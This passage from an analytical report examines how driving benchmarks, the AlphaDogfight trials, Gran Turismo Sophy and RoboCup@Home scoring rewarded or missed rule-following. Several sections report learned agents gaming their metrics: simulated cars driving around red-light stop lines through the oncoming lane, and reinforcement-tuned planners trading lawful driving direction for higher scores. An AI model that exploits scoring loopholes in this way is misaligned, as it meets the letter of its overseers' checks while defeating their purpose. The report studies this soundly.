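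### Results under the new formula

The revision has hardly been tested in competition. CARLA did not hold its challenge in 2025 and encouraged people to run the leaderboard on their own computers. *Interpretable Decision-Making for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports entering a car on the old version 1.0 leaderboard because it had 31 submissions, while version 2.0 had three. *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026) reports that the official test server was inactive by March 2026.

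Koran and colleagues therefore used the 20 validation routes in Town13, which they kept out of training. They applied the 2.1 formula and did not let any car stop early. They gave TransFuser++ an extra signal that estimates the risk of a collision from recent video. In one version they trained the signal on whole clips, and in another they trained it to pick out the moment of danger within a clip. They added each signal to the existing network with some further training, and they also trained a new network from scratch with the signal that picks out the moment of danger. Each result is an average of three runs:

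| Car | Route completion | Collisions per km | Driving score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original TransFuser++ | 39.3% | 1.65 | 4.44 |
| Signal trained on whole clips | 36.2% | 1.87 | 4.44 |
| Signal for the moment of danger | 41.9% | 1.61 | 5.07 |
| Same signal, network trained from scratch | 46.4% | 1.58 | 4.88 |

The highest score, 5.07, was 14% above the original car's. Koran and colleagues compared the two route by route and found that chance alone would produce such a gain less than 2% of the time. Yet the average distance between collisions grew only from 607 m to 622 m, so most of the improvement must have come from completing more of the routes and committing fewer or milder infractions of other kinds.

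Ranking these cars by score also gives a different order from ranking them by collisions per kilometer. The car with the signal trained on whole clips covered less of the route than the original and collided 14% more often per kilometer, but got the same score. The network trained from scratch drove the farthest and had the fewest collisions per kilometer, but came second because it committed more infractions of other kinds. Someone who cares mainly about collisions would choose it over the top-scoring car.

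Scores from the two versions are not comparable, as the organizers warn. TransFuser++, trained without Town13 and run without the early stop, scored 1.08 under version 2.0. Koran and colleagues' original car scored 4.44 in the same town under version 2.1, although it completed less of the route. The drop from 6.87 in 2024 to 5.07 in 2026 also does not show that driving got worse, because the formula, the town and the use of early stopping all differ.

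The revision did not change the training, validation and test routes or their scenarios, so anything teams learned about the secret routes under version 2.0 would still help them if the server reopened. Each team could then collect up to 240 more scores a year, because CARLA's current rules allow each team 20 submissions a month.

The infraction counts are more informative than either score. In Koran and colleagues' tests, the original TransFuser++ mostly obeyed the traffic lights and stop signs that the simulator checks, and violated them far less often than it collided with something. In Town13, it hit other vehicles about a third more often per kilometer than in the town where it had trained, and it hit pedestrians nearly seven times as often, though the number of pedestrian collisions was small.

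## Contest scores set beside separate tests of rule-following

CARLA checks whether cars obey traffic lights and stop signs, but traffic law has many more rules, and a driving score doesn't measure compliance with the rules it leaves out. Some researchers have therefore tested planners on one rule at a time, in scenes where a lawful car has to drive differently from an unlawful one.

### How little traffic law the scores contained

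The 2022 Driving SMARTS contest used traffic violations only as a tie-breaker and defined them narrowly, according to its proposal, *NeurIPS 2022 Competition* (Rasouli, Goebel and colleagues, 2022). At each moment, a speeding car received a penalty equal to its excess speed divided by half the speed limit, up to a maximum of 1. Driving in the wrong direction added another 1. In a 50 km/h zone, ten seconds at 60 km/h counted the same as four seconds of wrong-way driving, and a car at 100 km/h received the same speeding penalty as one at 75 km/h. The simulated traffic consisted only of vehicles, so the contest could not test whether a car gives way to pedestrians.

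Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues (2024), in *Towards learning-based planning*, describe nuPlan, a benchmark and contest built from 1,282 hours of human driving in four cities. Its closed-loop tests, in which the planner's actions change what happens next, score each scene as

M × (5T + 5P + 4S + 2C) / 16

M is the product of four factors, each of which can fall to zero for a different failure: causing a collision, leaving the drivable area, failing to make progress, or driving in a lane meant for oncoming traffic. The other terms range from 0 to 1. T covers keeping a safe time to collision, P progress along the route, S keeping to the speed limit, and C comfort.

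Under nuPlan's scoring formula, a car that gets no credit for speed-limit compliance (S) but is otherwise perfect scores 0.75. A car that runs a red light without endangering anyone can score 1, because the formula has no term for traffic lights or signs. The nuPlan data include the state of the lights, but Karnchanachari and colleagues inferred it from the movement of surrounding traffic, which may be too rough a basis for penalties.

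### One sign at a time

In *TrafficSignBench*, Smirnova, Zinkovich and colleagues (2026) built a much more detailed test. They chose 34 signs from the Russian traffic code that impose a definite duty and appear on Moscow's streets, and wrote a program to detect violations of each. Most of these signs have equivalents abroad, from 84% in France to 100% in Turkey. Some signs only end a restriction or repeat another sign's legal effect, so the 34 signs produced 29 types of scenario. Six types concern priority, four speed, eight obstacles and reserved lanes, and eleven the choice of route.

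The researchers placed the signs on real Moscow road layouts and arranged each scene so that the sign matters. In give-way scenes, a line of cars on the main road sets off just as the tested car approaches. In scenes with forbidden turns or no-entry roads, the shorter of two routes to the destination is forbidden. Each scenario type has 20 test maps with ten variants each, for a total of 5,800 test scenes.

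A run succeeds only if the car obeys the sign and reaches its destination. Without the second condition, a car that crashed before the forbidden turn would count as obeying the sign.

Smirnova and colleagues tested 17 planners. Eight were standard planners, eight were the same planners with the sign rules imposed from outside, and one was a standard planner with extra training on the signs. Five of the standard planners were versions of the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a simple formula for following the car ahead. Two others, PPO and the planner described in *CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025), had learned by trial and error in simulation. The eighth, PlanT 2.0, had learned by imitating an expert program.

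| Planner | Reached destination | Driving score | Obeyed sign and arrived |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaRL | 73.7% | 39.6 | 2.9% |
| PPO | 67.9% | 35.6 | 3.2% |
| PlanT 2.0 | 56.1% | 28.6 | 5.9% |
| IDM, default version | 66.4% | 35.7 | 7.2% |
| IDM, a more compliant version | 51.8% | 27.6 | 9.0% |
| PlanT 2.0 with sign training | 74.8% | 74.2 | 72.3% |
| CaRL with rules imposed | 81.3% | 80.9 | 80.0% |

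CaRL reached its destination more often than any other standard planner but had the lowest rate of lawful arrivals. In roughly seven runs out of ten, it arrived after breaking the rule on the sign. Among the eight standard planners, higher driving scores went with fewer lawful arrivals (rank correlation about −0.7). Smirnova and colleagues report −0.20 because they include the planner with sign training, which did well on both measures. Neither figure is strong evidence of a general pattern, since five of the eight standard planners are versions of one formula.

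Collision rates were a better guide to whether planners obeyed signs. Planners that crashed less obeyed more signs overall (a rank correlation of −0.93), but there was almost no correlation (+0.07) in the scenes about choosing a route, where a car can take a forbidden road without hitting anything.

The standard planners had done well on other benchmarks. CaRL scored about 91 out of 100 on a set of nuPlan scenes, and *PlanT 2.0* reports 92.4 on Bench2Drive, the benchmark with 150 m routes. But on the sign scenes, all the standard planners had driving scores below 40. High scores elsewhere therefore did not predict how these planners would treat signs. Because their driving scores on the sign scenes were low too, TrafficSignBench does not show a planner earning a high driving score while breaking the law on the same streets.

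### Planners that never received the signs

One objection is that the standard planners had no information about the signs. PlanT 2.0 has inputs for stop signs and traffic lights but none for no-entry signs. In training scenes with signs that restrict the direction of travel, the supplied route ran down the forbidden road. If the test scenes did the same, a planner that followed its route perfectly was bound to fail. All five versions of IDM scored 0% on the route-choice scenes, as expected of a formula that cannot detect signs.

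The other results support this objection. When Smirnova and colleagues imposed the sign rules on CaRL without altering its network, its success rate rose from 2.9% to 80.0%, so CaRL could already carry out most of the required maneuvers and lacked only the rules.

PlanT 2.0 improved almost as much when the researchers gave it the signs as an input and trained it on successful runs by the planners with imposed rules. They then replaced each sign with an unidentified object in 580 of the test scenes. The success rate in those scenes fell from 72.8% to 15.4%, so the planner had learned to use the signs and not just to drive more cautiously.

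The low scores are therefore evidence that the planners lack an ability the earlier benchmarks never measured. Those benchmarks had no signs, so a planner could not have gained anything by ignoring them, and the low scores do not show rule-gaming.

The omission still matters because teams tend to build for what a benchmark scores. Jaeger and colleagues designed CaRL's training reward so that the best possible driving under it would also be the best possible under CARLA's driving score, though they added a penalty for speeding, which CARLA's score leaves out. According to *PlanT 2.0*, the original PlanT matched its expert's score on the first CARLA leaderboard while ignoring pedestrians and failing to respect stop signs. The simulator included those rules, but a planner could reach the top without following them.

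There is also some evidence that training for a score can make a planner worse at a rule the score omits. It comes from NAVSIM, a benchmark in which planners propose a path for a recorded scene. According to *PlanWAM* (2026), the first version of NAVSIM's score covered collisions, staying on the drivable area, time to collision, progress and comfort, but gave no weight to driving on the correct side of the road.

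*When the Score Becomes the Target* (2026) examined two versions of a driving system called ReCogDrive that developers had trained further by reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for good results. Both scored higher on NAVSIM than versions trained only to imitate human driving, but they kept to the correct direction less often. The same happened with a second system, TOAD, which searches for the path with the highest predicted score. When TOAD used NAVSIM's second scoring formula, which includes direction, its direction compliance rose slightly. A third system, NoRD, did not show this tradeoff between score and compliance.

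Missing information can't explain every failure either. *Safe2Drive* (Sahu, Panda and colleagues, 2026) tested two camera-equipped driving systems, LEAD and SimLingo, on 100 new scenes with work zones, jaywalkers and people hidden behind vehicles or buildings. It kept Bench2Drive's scoring formula, so any change in the score had to come from the scenes. LEAD's score fell from 94.7 to 40.0 and SimLingo's from 85.1 to 41.0, erasing LEAD's advantage of almost ten points.

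In clear daylight, LEAD ran a red light on three of 34 routes and SimLingo on four. In fog and storms, LEAD did so on none of 66 routes and SimLingo on two. These counts are too small to show that good weather makes the systems worse, but poor visibility doesn't account for the violations. In one stormy scene, SimLingo hit a child at 36 km/h, 0.65 seconds after the child came into view. LEAD, which had 1.2 seconds, braked but then sped up again and hit the child at 21 km/h.

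### Rules that reward resemblance to a human

A score can also count things that have little to do with law or safety. Many driving tests start from a recording of a human driver, and some penalize a planner for straying from what that driver did. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues, 2026) reports how much this penalty affected the team's own planner, W-SQP. Most of the team work at Torc Robotics, a subsidiary of Daimler Truck.

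W-SQP was run through 150 scenes from recorded traffic and compared with an exact replay of the human driver, using 25 rules. Sixteen concern safety and law, including collisions, red lights, crosswalks and speed limits. Seven are mostly about smooth driving. The last two require the car to stay within 2.4 m and 4 m, respectively, of where the human was at the same moment. The replay scores 100% on both by definition, however well or badly the human drove.

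W-SQP's average compliance was only 0.04 percentage points below the human's on the sixteen rules about safety and law, but 10.1 points below on the two resemblance rules. With all 25 rules weighted equally, W-SQP's compliance was 1.04 points lower, and the resemblance rules account for 2 × 10.1 / 25 = 0.81 points of that gap.

In one dense-traffic scene with 290 vehicles, W-SQP chose a different gap from the human driver and was more than 2.4 m from the human's position for much of the run. It complied 0.4 points better than the human with the sixteen safety and legal rules, but 15 points worse with the two resemblance rules. In a total that weights every rule equally, the improvement adds 0.26 points and the loss of resemblance subtracts 1.2. W-SQP would therefore rank below the human, despite driving slightly more safely, unless it made up the difference on smoothness.

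The 0.4 points are weak evidence because a replayed human cannot react to the simulated traffic, which may make W-SQP look better by comparison on following distance and clearance. The results from all 150 scenes are better evidence. If only differences of more than half a point count, W-SQP won 32 scenes against the human and lost 44 under all 25 rules. Under the 16 safety and legal rules alone, it won 34 and lost 30.

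Hajieghrary and colleagues propose that benchmarks publish two numbers. The first would cover safety and law and would decide the ranking. The second would report resemblance to the recorded driver, for information only. They add that the first number must also reward progress along the assigned route, since a parked car breaks very few rules. Their results for four ways of driving show how different the two numbers can be:

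| Driver | Safety and legal rules | Resemblance rules |
|---|---|---|
| Replay of the human | 93.7% | 100% |
| W-SQP | 93.6% | 89.9% |
| Simple reactive controller | 91.8% | 33.0% |
| Planner modeled on the first nuPlan challenge's closed-loop winner | 91.5% | 67.9% |

The last two score almost the same on safety and law. But if all 25 rules were weighted equally, the nuPlan-style planner's total would be about 1.4 points higher because it drove more like the recorded human.

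The researchers wrote both the rules and the planner that benefits from the change, although they sorted the rules by definition before looking at results. Their data also give a reason to keep publishing the second number. Among the sixteen safety and legal rules, W-SQP fell furthest behind the human on the three that cover speeding, leaving the drivable surface and driving onto ground unfit for cars. Its compliance with these three rules fell by 4.8 points on average in the half of the scenes where it strayed farthest from the human, and did not fall in the other half. Straying far from the human can therefore be a sign that something has gone wrong, even if it is a poor reason to deduct points.

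According to Hajieghrary and colleagues, nuPlan's closed-loop score does not measure how closely a planner's driving resembles a human's. But the first nuPlan challenge ranked teams on the average of two closed-loop scores and an open-loop score, which measures only how closely a planned path matches the human's. Including the open-loop score can reverse a ranking, as Karnchanachari and colleagues' example planners show. IDM beat UrbanDriver, a planner trained to imitate people, in both closed-loop tests, by 0.73 to 0.68 and 0.76 to 0.67, but UrbanDriver won the open-loop test by 0.90 to 0.30. Under the challenge's formula, UrbanDriver would average 0.75 and IDM 0.60.

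Human drivers don't always obey the law either. In *Traffic and Safety Rule Compliance of Humans in Diverse Driving Situations*, Kurenkov, Marvi and colleagues (2024) checked road users in several collections of recorded traffic. They flagged 0.88% of those in nuPlan's training data for crossing a solid line and 1.32% for exceeding 14 m/s (about 50 km/h). The speed threshold ignores the posted limit, so some of the drivers flagged for speed were within the law.

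NAVSIM's second version gives the planner full marks on any rule for which the recorded human driver scored zero. This is sensible when the human had to cross a line to get around a stopped truck. But if the human was careless, the planner can break the same rule without losing points.

### How a rule test can be overfitted

Testing each rule separately shows which rules a planner breaks, and whether it fails by disobeying them or by driving badly. With sign training, PlanT 2.0 obeyed the sign in 96.6% of all test scenes, but in only about 81% of those at crosswalks and roundabouts. It never broke the rule for one of the route-choice signs, yet it succeeded in only 36% of those runs because it often crashed or left the road. These two problems need different fixes, and the overall success rate of 72.3% doesn't distinguish them.

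Once such a test is public, teams can train for it, and Smirnova and colleagues have shown that this can work well. For each scenario type, they trained PlanT 2.0 on 80 maps and tested it on 20 new ones. They separated the two sets before placing any signs, so the planner could not have memorized the test streets. But the same program generated both sets, all the maps came from Moscow, and each scene centered on one main rule. The planner also received the identity of each sign directly rather than having to recognize it through a camera. Its 72.3% result is good evidence that it can follow these signs on unfamiliar Moscow streets, but weaker evidence that it can handle a junction where three rules apply at once.

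PlanT 2.0 had learned shortcuts from its earlier training. When its developers moved a construction site to the opposite lane, the planner swerved as if the site were blocking its own lane. When they removed the traffic cones but left the large warning sign in the road, it failed to react. A planner could learn a similar shortcut from TrafficSignBench. For example, it could learn that a line of cars always sets off as the planner approaches a main road, and wait for that line instead of checking the traffic.

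The program that detects violations can be exploited too. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, trained cars in a simulated copy of the Estonian city of Tartu. They penalized cars for crossing a stop line at a red light, but each line covered only the lane entering the junction. Some cars learned to drive around the line by using the oncoming lane. The trick became apparent when the researchers moved the trained software to the CARLA simulator, which detects red-light violations differently.

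Switching to a second detector created another problem. Sisask and colleagues watched 110 of the red-light violations that CARLA had recorded and estimated that only 16% involved the trick. In the rest, the car had crossed the line legally, but the light had turned red before the car was fully inside the junction. CARLA counts this as a violation, but the training program did not.

They also watched 117 stop-sign violations. The cars had never received a penalty for ignoring stop signs and generally stopped only when another vehicle was coming. In 62% of the violations, the car had no one to give way to. In another 24%, it stopped for traffic, but before or after the sign. In the remaining 14%, it failed to stop and created a dangerous situation. CARLA's driving score deducts the same amount for each violation.

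## Head-to-head contests where aggression wins, and what followed under stricter rules

The traffic-sign tests let researchers distinguish a missing rule from a missing ability, because CaRL obeyed most signs once they imposed the rules on it. In a head-to-head contest, an agent may be able to follow a rule but lose by doing so, because its opponent gains whatever it gives up. Two well-documented cases, a simulated fighter pilot and a simulated racing driver, give some evidence of what happens to winning behavior when a rule of conduct applies.

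### Dogfights without the training rules

DARPA held the AlphaDogfight Trials in 2019 and 2020 to prepare for Air Combat Evolution (ACE), a larger program that aims to build pilots' trust in AI that flies fighter aircraft. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) is an account by staff of the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL), which built the simulator and ran the events. Eight teams wrote software agents that flew simulated F-16s in dogfights (close-range fights). The agents fought APL's own agents in November 2019 and January 2020, and each other in an online scrimmage that May. In the three-day final in August 2020, the best four went through to a knockout, with 20 fights per match and neither side starting at an advantage.

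Heron Systems, a company of about 30 people, won its semifinal 17–2 and the final against Lockheed Martin 16–4. Its agent, Falco, then beat a human F-16 pilot 5–0. The pilot, known only by the call sign Banger, had graduated from the Air Force's course for F-16 weapons instructors.

If the two finalists had been equally good, Heron's Falco would have had less than a 1% chance of winning at least 16 of the 20 fights, so it was almost certainly the better agent under these rules. The match against Banger is weaker evidence, because a pilot who could win 45% of such fights would still lose five in a row about one time in 20.

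Pope, Ide and colleagues (2021), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*, explain the scoring. Most of them worked on Lockheed Martin's entry. The simulated aircraft had no gun to fire. An agent did damage whenever its opponent was between 500 and 3,000 ft away and within about one degree of straight ahead. The damage per second was

(3000 − d) / 2500

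where d is the distance in feet, so a second of good aim at 500 ft did five times as much damage as one at 2,500 ft. An aircraft lost if it ran out of health or flew below 1,000 ft. If neither had lost after 300 seconds, the fight was a draw.

Falco turned toward its opponent at once and flew straight at it while shooting. The Center for Public Integrity reports that it veered away at the last moment, sometimes within 100 ft of a collision. In training, Air Force pilots may not pass within 500 ft of each other. They also may not shoot from an angle of more than 135 degrees, according to Aviation Week's *DARPA*, an article on the final. Directly behind the target is 0 degrees and head-on is 180. The simulator enforced neither limit, so Falco could use the head-on attack that the training rules forbid and that DeMay and colleagues call key to Heron's success.

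Lockheed Martin's agent was somewhat more cautious and lost points as a result. It appeared to break off at about 800 ft to get into a better position for the next exchange, while Falco kept coming. If two aircraft approach head-on at a steady speed and both aim perfectly, about 23% of the damage that either can do comes between 800 and 500 ft, so an agent that breaks off at 800 ft gives that up. Pope and colleagues report that their agent scored 7% more hits than Falco, but from farther away, and that it usually lost in the first exchange, with Falco barely surviving. When their agent survived that exchange, it generally gained the better position. A ban on head-on shots might therefore have changed the result of the final, although Heron would presumably have trained for that rule too.

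Pope and colleagues suspect that the caution came from their training method, which gave the aircraft ten times their normal health and so made it worth surviving for a later exchange. Safety rules had nothing to do with it. Their agent also took head-on shots, and it too beat a graduate of the instructor course 5–0. So an agent could beat a human pilot without pressing as close as Falco did, but pressing that close helped against another good agent.

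Calling this rule-gaming would be unfair. DeMay and colleagues list three questions the trials were meant to answer, none of which concerns safe flying: whether an AI can learn close-range air combat, whether a contest can attract companies other than the usual defense contractors, and whether this way of running a program speeds up development. DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020) gives the goal as earning fighter pilots' respect. The distance and angle limits also exist for training, and Banger told Aviation Week of wanting an autonomous aircraft to take exactly this kind of shot in a real war.

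Still, a real pilot has reasons to keep some distance even in war. The Center for Public Integrity points out that a pilot who destroys an enemy at very close range may fly into the wreckage. The scoring did not account for that danger. The simulator also gave each agent exact information about both aircraft, without the errors of real sensors, and Banger felt none of the physical strain of hard turns. The program's manager, Dan Javorsek, warned that the AI might have been "latching onto some weird digital artifact", according to The Next Web's *An AI just embarrassed the US Air Force in a virtual dogfight* (2020).

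### One rule that counted and one that did not

The 1,000 ft floor was a kind of safety rule, and breaking it lost the fight. Heron's lead developer told Aviation Week that in the earlier trials its agents flew through the floor in almost half of their defensive situations. The team then set out to eliminate these losses before the final. In the last fight, Banger took the combat down toward the floor, and Falco stayed above it.

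Lockheed Martin's team penalized its agent in training for flying too low. In 300 test fights against three opponents, the version it entered lost 57 times, but never because it flew below the minimum altitude. Another team's agent, one of four in the knockout, crashed three times on the last day.

Passing within 500 ft carried no penalty, and Javorsek told Aviation Week that both aircraft "were violating routinely" the limits on distance and angle. Banger, who flew one of the aircraft, knew the training rules and could certainly follow them. He said that training habits made such close passes uncomfortable, and that the AI would exploit this.

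Agents at first could not stay above the floor, and they learned to because the contest penalized going below it. Their violations of the 500 ft limit don't show whether they could have kept their distance, since they had no reason to. DARPA could have found out by counting any pass within 500 ft as a loss. Rerunning the final under that rule with the same agents would have shown how much the results depended on close passes. Rerunning it again after the teams had retrained their agents would have shown whether agents could learn to win without such passes. The published accounts of the trials do not mention a test like this. The next flights under training rules took place in a real aircraft, so far more than the rules had changed.

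### From the simulator to the X-62A

For ACE, DARPA and the Air Force used the X-62A, a modified F-16 that can imitate other aircraft in flight. Agents from four developers flew it over a 17-hour period in December 2022 (Trimble, *Four AI Agents Tested For First Time On X-62A*). By September 2023, the team had made 21 test flights and changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software (Kohler, 2024, *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*).

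That September the X-62A flew dogfights against an F-16 flown by a human pilot. The team began with defensive maneuvers, moved on to offensive ones and finished with nose-to-nose passes. Safety pilots sat in the X-62A and could disconnect the AI, but Kohler reports that they never had to during the dogfights.

In the real-world flight tests that followed AlphaDogfight, the training rules were requirements. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* quotes a Defense Department statement that lists collision avoidance as a safety requirement, and combat training rules and "clear avenues of fire" as ethical requirements. James Valpiani, who headed the Air Force's test pilot school, told Defense One (2024) that trust in the ACE program means compliance. Shield AI, one of the companies that supplied agents, describes in *Autonomy for the World* the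 limits at which a fight had to stop, including a minimum altitude of 10,000 ft, ten times AlphaDogfight's floor.

The closest pass was at 2,000 ft. Under AlphaDogfight's damage formula, a fighter that stayed at least that far away could do only 16% of the damage available in a head-on approach. An agent trained on that formula alone would have had an incentive to come closer, so the rules must have changed either how the developers trained their agents or what the aircraft allowed the agents to do.

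The agents in the first live flights were probably not the ones from AlphaDogfight. DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) names EpiSci, PhysicsAI, Shield AI and APL as the developers. EpiSci and PhysicsAI had competed in AlphaDogfight, but neither had reached the final match. Heron is not on the list, though Shield AI had bought the company in 2021, so some of its work may have carried over. Even a direct descendant of Falco would have needed new training for real sensors and new limits. The flights are evidence that some learned agents can dogfight within training rules, but they don't show whether Falco could have done so, or how much less effective it would have been under those rules.

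### How much a record of no violations is worth

The Debrief quotes Valpiani as saying of the X-62A tests that "there were no violations of the training rules". This is not enough to conclude, as FLYING's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft* does, that the AI flew just as safely as a human pilot, because nobody has published how many chances the agents had to break a rule.

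If each of the 21 flights counts as one trial, an agent that broke a rule in one flight out of eight would still have had about a 6% chance of a clean record. If each close pass counts as a trial instead, and each flight included ten of them, a clean record would rule out, at 95% confidence, any rate above about one violation in 70 passes. The published reports don't give the number of passes, so an outsider can't choose between these figures.

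The 21 flights also tested more than one version of the agent. The team changed an average of almost 5,000 lines of software per flight and, according to FLYING, retrained the AI daily. Defense One reports that the aircraft could switch between versions of an agent in the air. If the final version flew three times without breaking a rule, it could still, at the same confidence level, break one in up to 63% of flights.

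Frequent changes are normal in a test program, and keeping a clean record through them deserves credit. That credit goes mainly to the team's way of working, which included simulation, gradual steps and supervision, and only partly to any one agent.

The aircraft may also deserve some of the credit. Before saying that there were no violations, Valpiani said the X-62A's special safety features had allowed the team to take more technical risk. An official quoted by AFRL, the Air Force Research Laboratory, describes a "safety trip system" that lets the team fly updated agents within hours. If such a system stops an agent just before it breaks a limit, no violation is recorded. Kohler's account that the pilots never used their switch covers only the dogfights, and it does not rule out automatic interventions. A count of all interventions, automatic and human, would be more useful than the statement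 that there were no violations.

The clean record would also mean more if the results of the fights were public, because an agent can avoid breaking most rules of close combat by staying far from its opponent. Officials declined to give the AI's wins and losses, citing national security, according to Breaking Defense's *In a ‘world first,’ DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet*. DARPA's program manager, Ryan Hefron, argued that asking who won misses much of what the team tested. That is reasonable for a research program, but without the results, outsiders can't judge how obeying the rules affected the AI's chances of winning.

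Some evidence suggests that the agents did more than keep away. DefenseScoop reported that in December 2023 Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, described a DARPA briefing on combat between crewed and uncrewed fighters and said the AI "wins routinely" in the way the test was structured. Kendall gave no figures and may have been including simulated fights.

Staying within the rules during the nose-to-nose passes also took real ability, whether from the agent or from the systems around it. Kohler gives a speed of 1,200 mph at the closest distance of 2,000 ft. If the aircraft were approaching each other at that speed, they were just over a second from collision and less than a second from the 500 ft limit.

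Later work with the X-62A has addressed Javorsek's worry about simulator artifacts. Aerospace America describes a project called Have Remy, in which students at the test pilot school and Lockheed Martin engineers trained agents in 2025 to avoid incoming missiles, then flew them on the X-62A. The project also tested software that monitors how closely an agent's behavior in flight matches its behavior in simulation, according to The Aviationist's *Lockheed Martin Tests Missile Evasion AI on X-62 VISTA* (2026). Such monitoring could show when a clean record in simulation no longer reliably predicts how the agent will behave in the real aircraft, but a match would not by itself show that the agent obeys a rule.

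### A racing agent that had to learn manners

In racing, a rule against dangerous contact applies during the contest. *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning* (Wurman, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) describes Gran Turismo Sophy, an agent that Sony AI trained to race in a realistic PlayStation game. Real driverless cars were not yet ready to race head-to-head. Wurman and colleagues note that the Indy Autonomous Challenge in 2021 cut its planned head-to-head race back to time trials and simple obstacle avoidance.

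Human judges called stewards review incidents in these races. If they penalize a driver, the game forces that car to slow to 100 km/h in certain parts of the track until it has served its penalty. The stewards allow a little accidental contact. The rules on anything more are ambiguous, and the decision depends on context, such as how the contact affected the other car's race.

This made the rule hard to turn into a training signal. Sophy received data from the game on whether two cars had touched, but not on whether the contact deserved a penalty. The team first tried to write formulas that assigned blame for each collision. The results got worse as the team tried to model blame more accurately, and stewards and test drivers judged the agents much too aggressive. Wurman and colleagues do not say why. A likely reason is that an agent penalized only for collisions it causes has little incentive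 to avoid those attributed to another driver.

For the final races, the team penalized Sophy for every collision, whoever was at fault, and added further penalties for the worst kinds. The training reward had these parts that bear on contact:

| Part of the reward | When it applied | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Passing bonus | Sophy gained ground on a nearby car | Proportional to the distance gained; negative if Sophy lost ground |
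| Any-collision penalty | Sophy touched another car, whoever was at fault | Fixed |
| Rear-end penalty | Sophy hit a car in front | Proportional to the square of the difference in speed |
| Unsporting-collision penalty | Sophy hit a car from behind or the side on a straight, or touched one in a curve without having been hit from behind | Fixed; used only on the fastest track |

Because the penalty grew with the square of the speed difference, running into a car at a difference of 20 km/h was penalized four times as heavily as at 10 km/h. The team needed the last penalty at Sarthe, the fastest track, because simply raising the penalty for all collisions made Sophy very timid. A timid car loses places, so the team had to find penalties that discouraged bad contact without discouraging racing.

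Sophy's driving also depended on which opponents it trained against. Human drivers sometimes brake slightly earlier for a corner than Sophy would. An agent that had raced only against copies of itself would not have learned to allow for this, so it would hit the human's car from behind and get a penalty. This resembles overfitting to a course, except that the agent overfits to its opponents. Training against only the game's built-in drivers made Sophy too aggressive, and training against aggressive opponents made it less competitive, so the team used a mixture of opponents.

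Wurman and colleagues also tested the effect of the collision penalties by training versions of Sophy without some or all of them. They raced four cars of each version against four of the final Sophy ten times at Sarthe. The versions with fewer penalties were notably more aggressive, and stewards and test drivers judged them "much too unsportsmanlike". Since the track and the opponents stayed the same, this is good evidence that the penalties improved Sophy's conduct. But the researchers measured conduct partly by counting "questionable collisions", which they call only a rough indication of what stewards would penalize.

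### From a loss in July to a win in October

Four Sophy cars raced four of the world's best Gran Turismo drivers on July 2, 2021, and again on October 21. Each event had three races, with points for finishing position and double points at Sarthe. The human team won 86–70 in July, and Sophy won 104–52 in October.

The scores don't show that Sophy was driving more fairly. Between the matches, the team changed the training program, enlarged the neural network, adjusted the inputs and rewards, and improved the mix of opponents. Any of these changes could have made Sophy faster, fairer or both. Starting positions also helped Sophy in October. Its cars started first, third, fifth and seventh, so they would have won 88–68 if every car had finished where it started. They gained another 16 points by overtaking.

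Wurman and colleagues report contact penalties only for the October match. At Sarthe, which had the most incidents, Sophy's cars received two penalties for excessive contact, and the human drivers received one penalty and two warnings. These numbers are too small to show which team drove more fairly. Sophy's team won that race 50 to 28 on points, so the penalties were not large enough to change the outcome.

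Some of Sophy's good conduct came from people choosing among saved versions of the agent. As training continued, Sophy got slightly better at one skill and slightly worse at another, so the team saved many versions. It compared their lap times and collisions, and a committee picked those that seemed the most competitive and best behaved. A formula could not capture everything the stewards cared about, but experienced drivers could recognize it, so test drivers raced the remaining candidates and their opinions counted in the final choice.

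The start at Sarthe remained difficult because all eight cars accelerated from a standstill into a tight sequence of bends. Eight Sophy cars could get through fairly smoothly, but starts with human drivers always involved a fair amount of bumping. Sophy had trained under the rule against contact throughout, so its problem here was coping with crowded, unpredictable driving. In October the team used one version of Sophy that started acceptably and switched to a slightly more competitive one after 2,100 m. The Sophy car in first place still collided with a human driver in the opening bends, slid off the track and fell to last, then recovered to win.

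Right after the official race, the same drivers held a friendly rematch in which Sophy used its starting version, chosen for its acceptable starts, for the whole distance. The similar results suggest that this version was not much slower, though one race is too few to measure a small difference.

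## What rulebooks show about organizers' responses

Sony AI's team had to rework its penalties before stewards and test drivers found Sophy's driving acceptable. Contest organizers also revise their rules when they dislike the behavior the old ones reward, but by then teams have built robots for the old version. A new clause in a rulebook is good evidence that the organizers saw a problem, but weaker evidence that teams were exploiting a loophole, because organizers also change rules to make a contest more difficult for teams, or cheaper or easier to run. Revisions are most informative when the organizers gave a reason and somebody recorded what happened next.

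### Household robots and the search for a fair test

In RoboCup@Home, a league for household robots, robots have done chores since 2006 in a mock apartment whose layout teams don't see until they arrive. Matamoros, Seib and Paulus (2018), in *Trends, Challenges and Adopted Strategies in RoboCup@Home*, describe how the rules changed over the first eleven years. They had competed and refereed in the league since 2009, so they knew it well but were not neutral observers.

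For the first two years, a robot scored only if it completed the whole task, so one could learn almost nothing from the scores about which abilities worked. A robot that found the right drink, carried it through two rooms and dropped it at the last moment would have scored the same as one that never moved.

In 2008 the organizers divided each test into a series of goals, and a robot had to reach each goal before trying the next. This let them estimate how much each ability contributed to the results. They also planned to raise the difficulty every third year and only fine-tune the rules in between, which gave teams time to catch up.

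But a fixed order of goals made the early goals far too important. From 2010, a test normally began with the robot waiting for a door to open, entering and receiving a command. A robot that managed each step 80% of the time would reach the actual chore in only 51% of runs. Loose USB connectors and background noise made such failures more common, and teams with excellent robot arms left without having shown them.

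By 2013 the league's technical committee had noticed a general fall in performance, including on tasks that people considered more or less solved. In 2014 it added a test of basic skills, and most robots did badly on that too, although the tasks were fairly simple. So the order of the goals was probably not the only problem.

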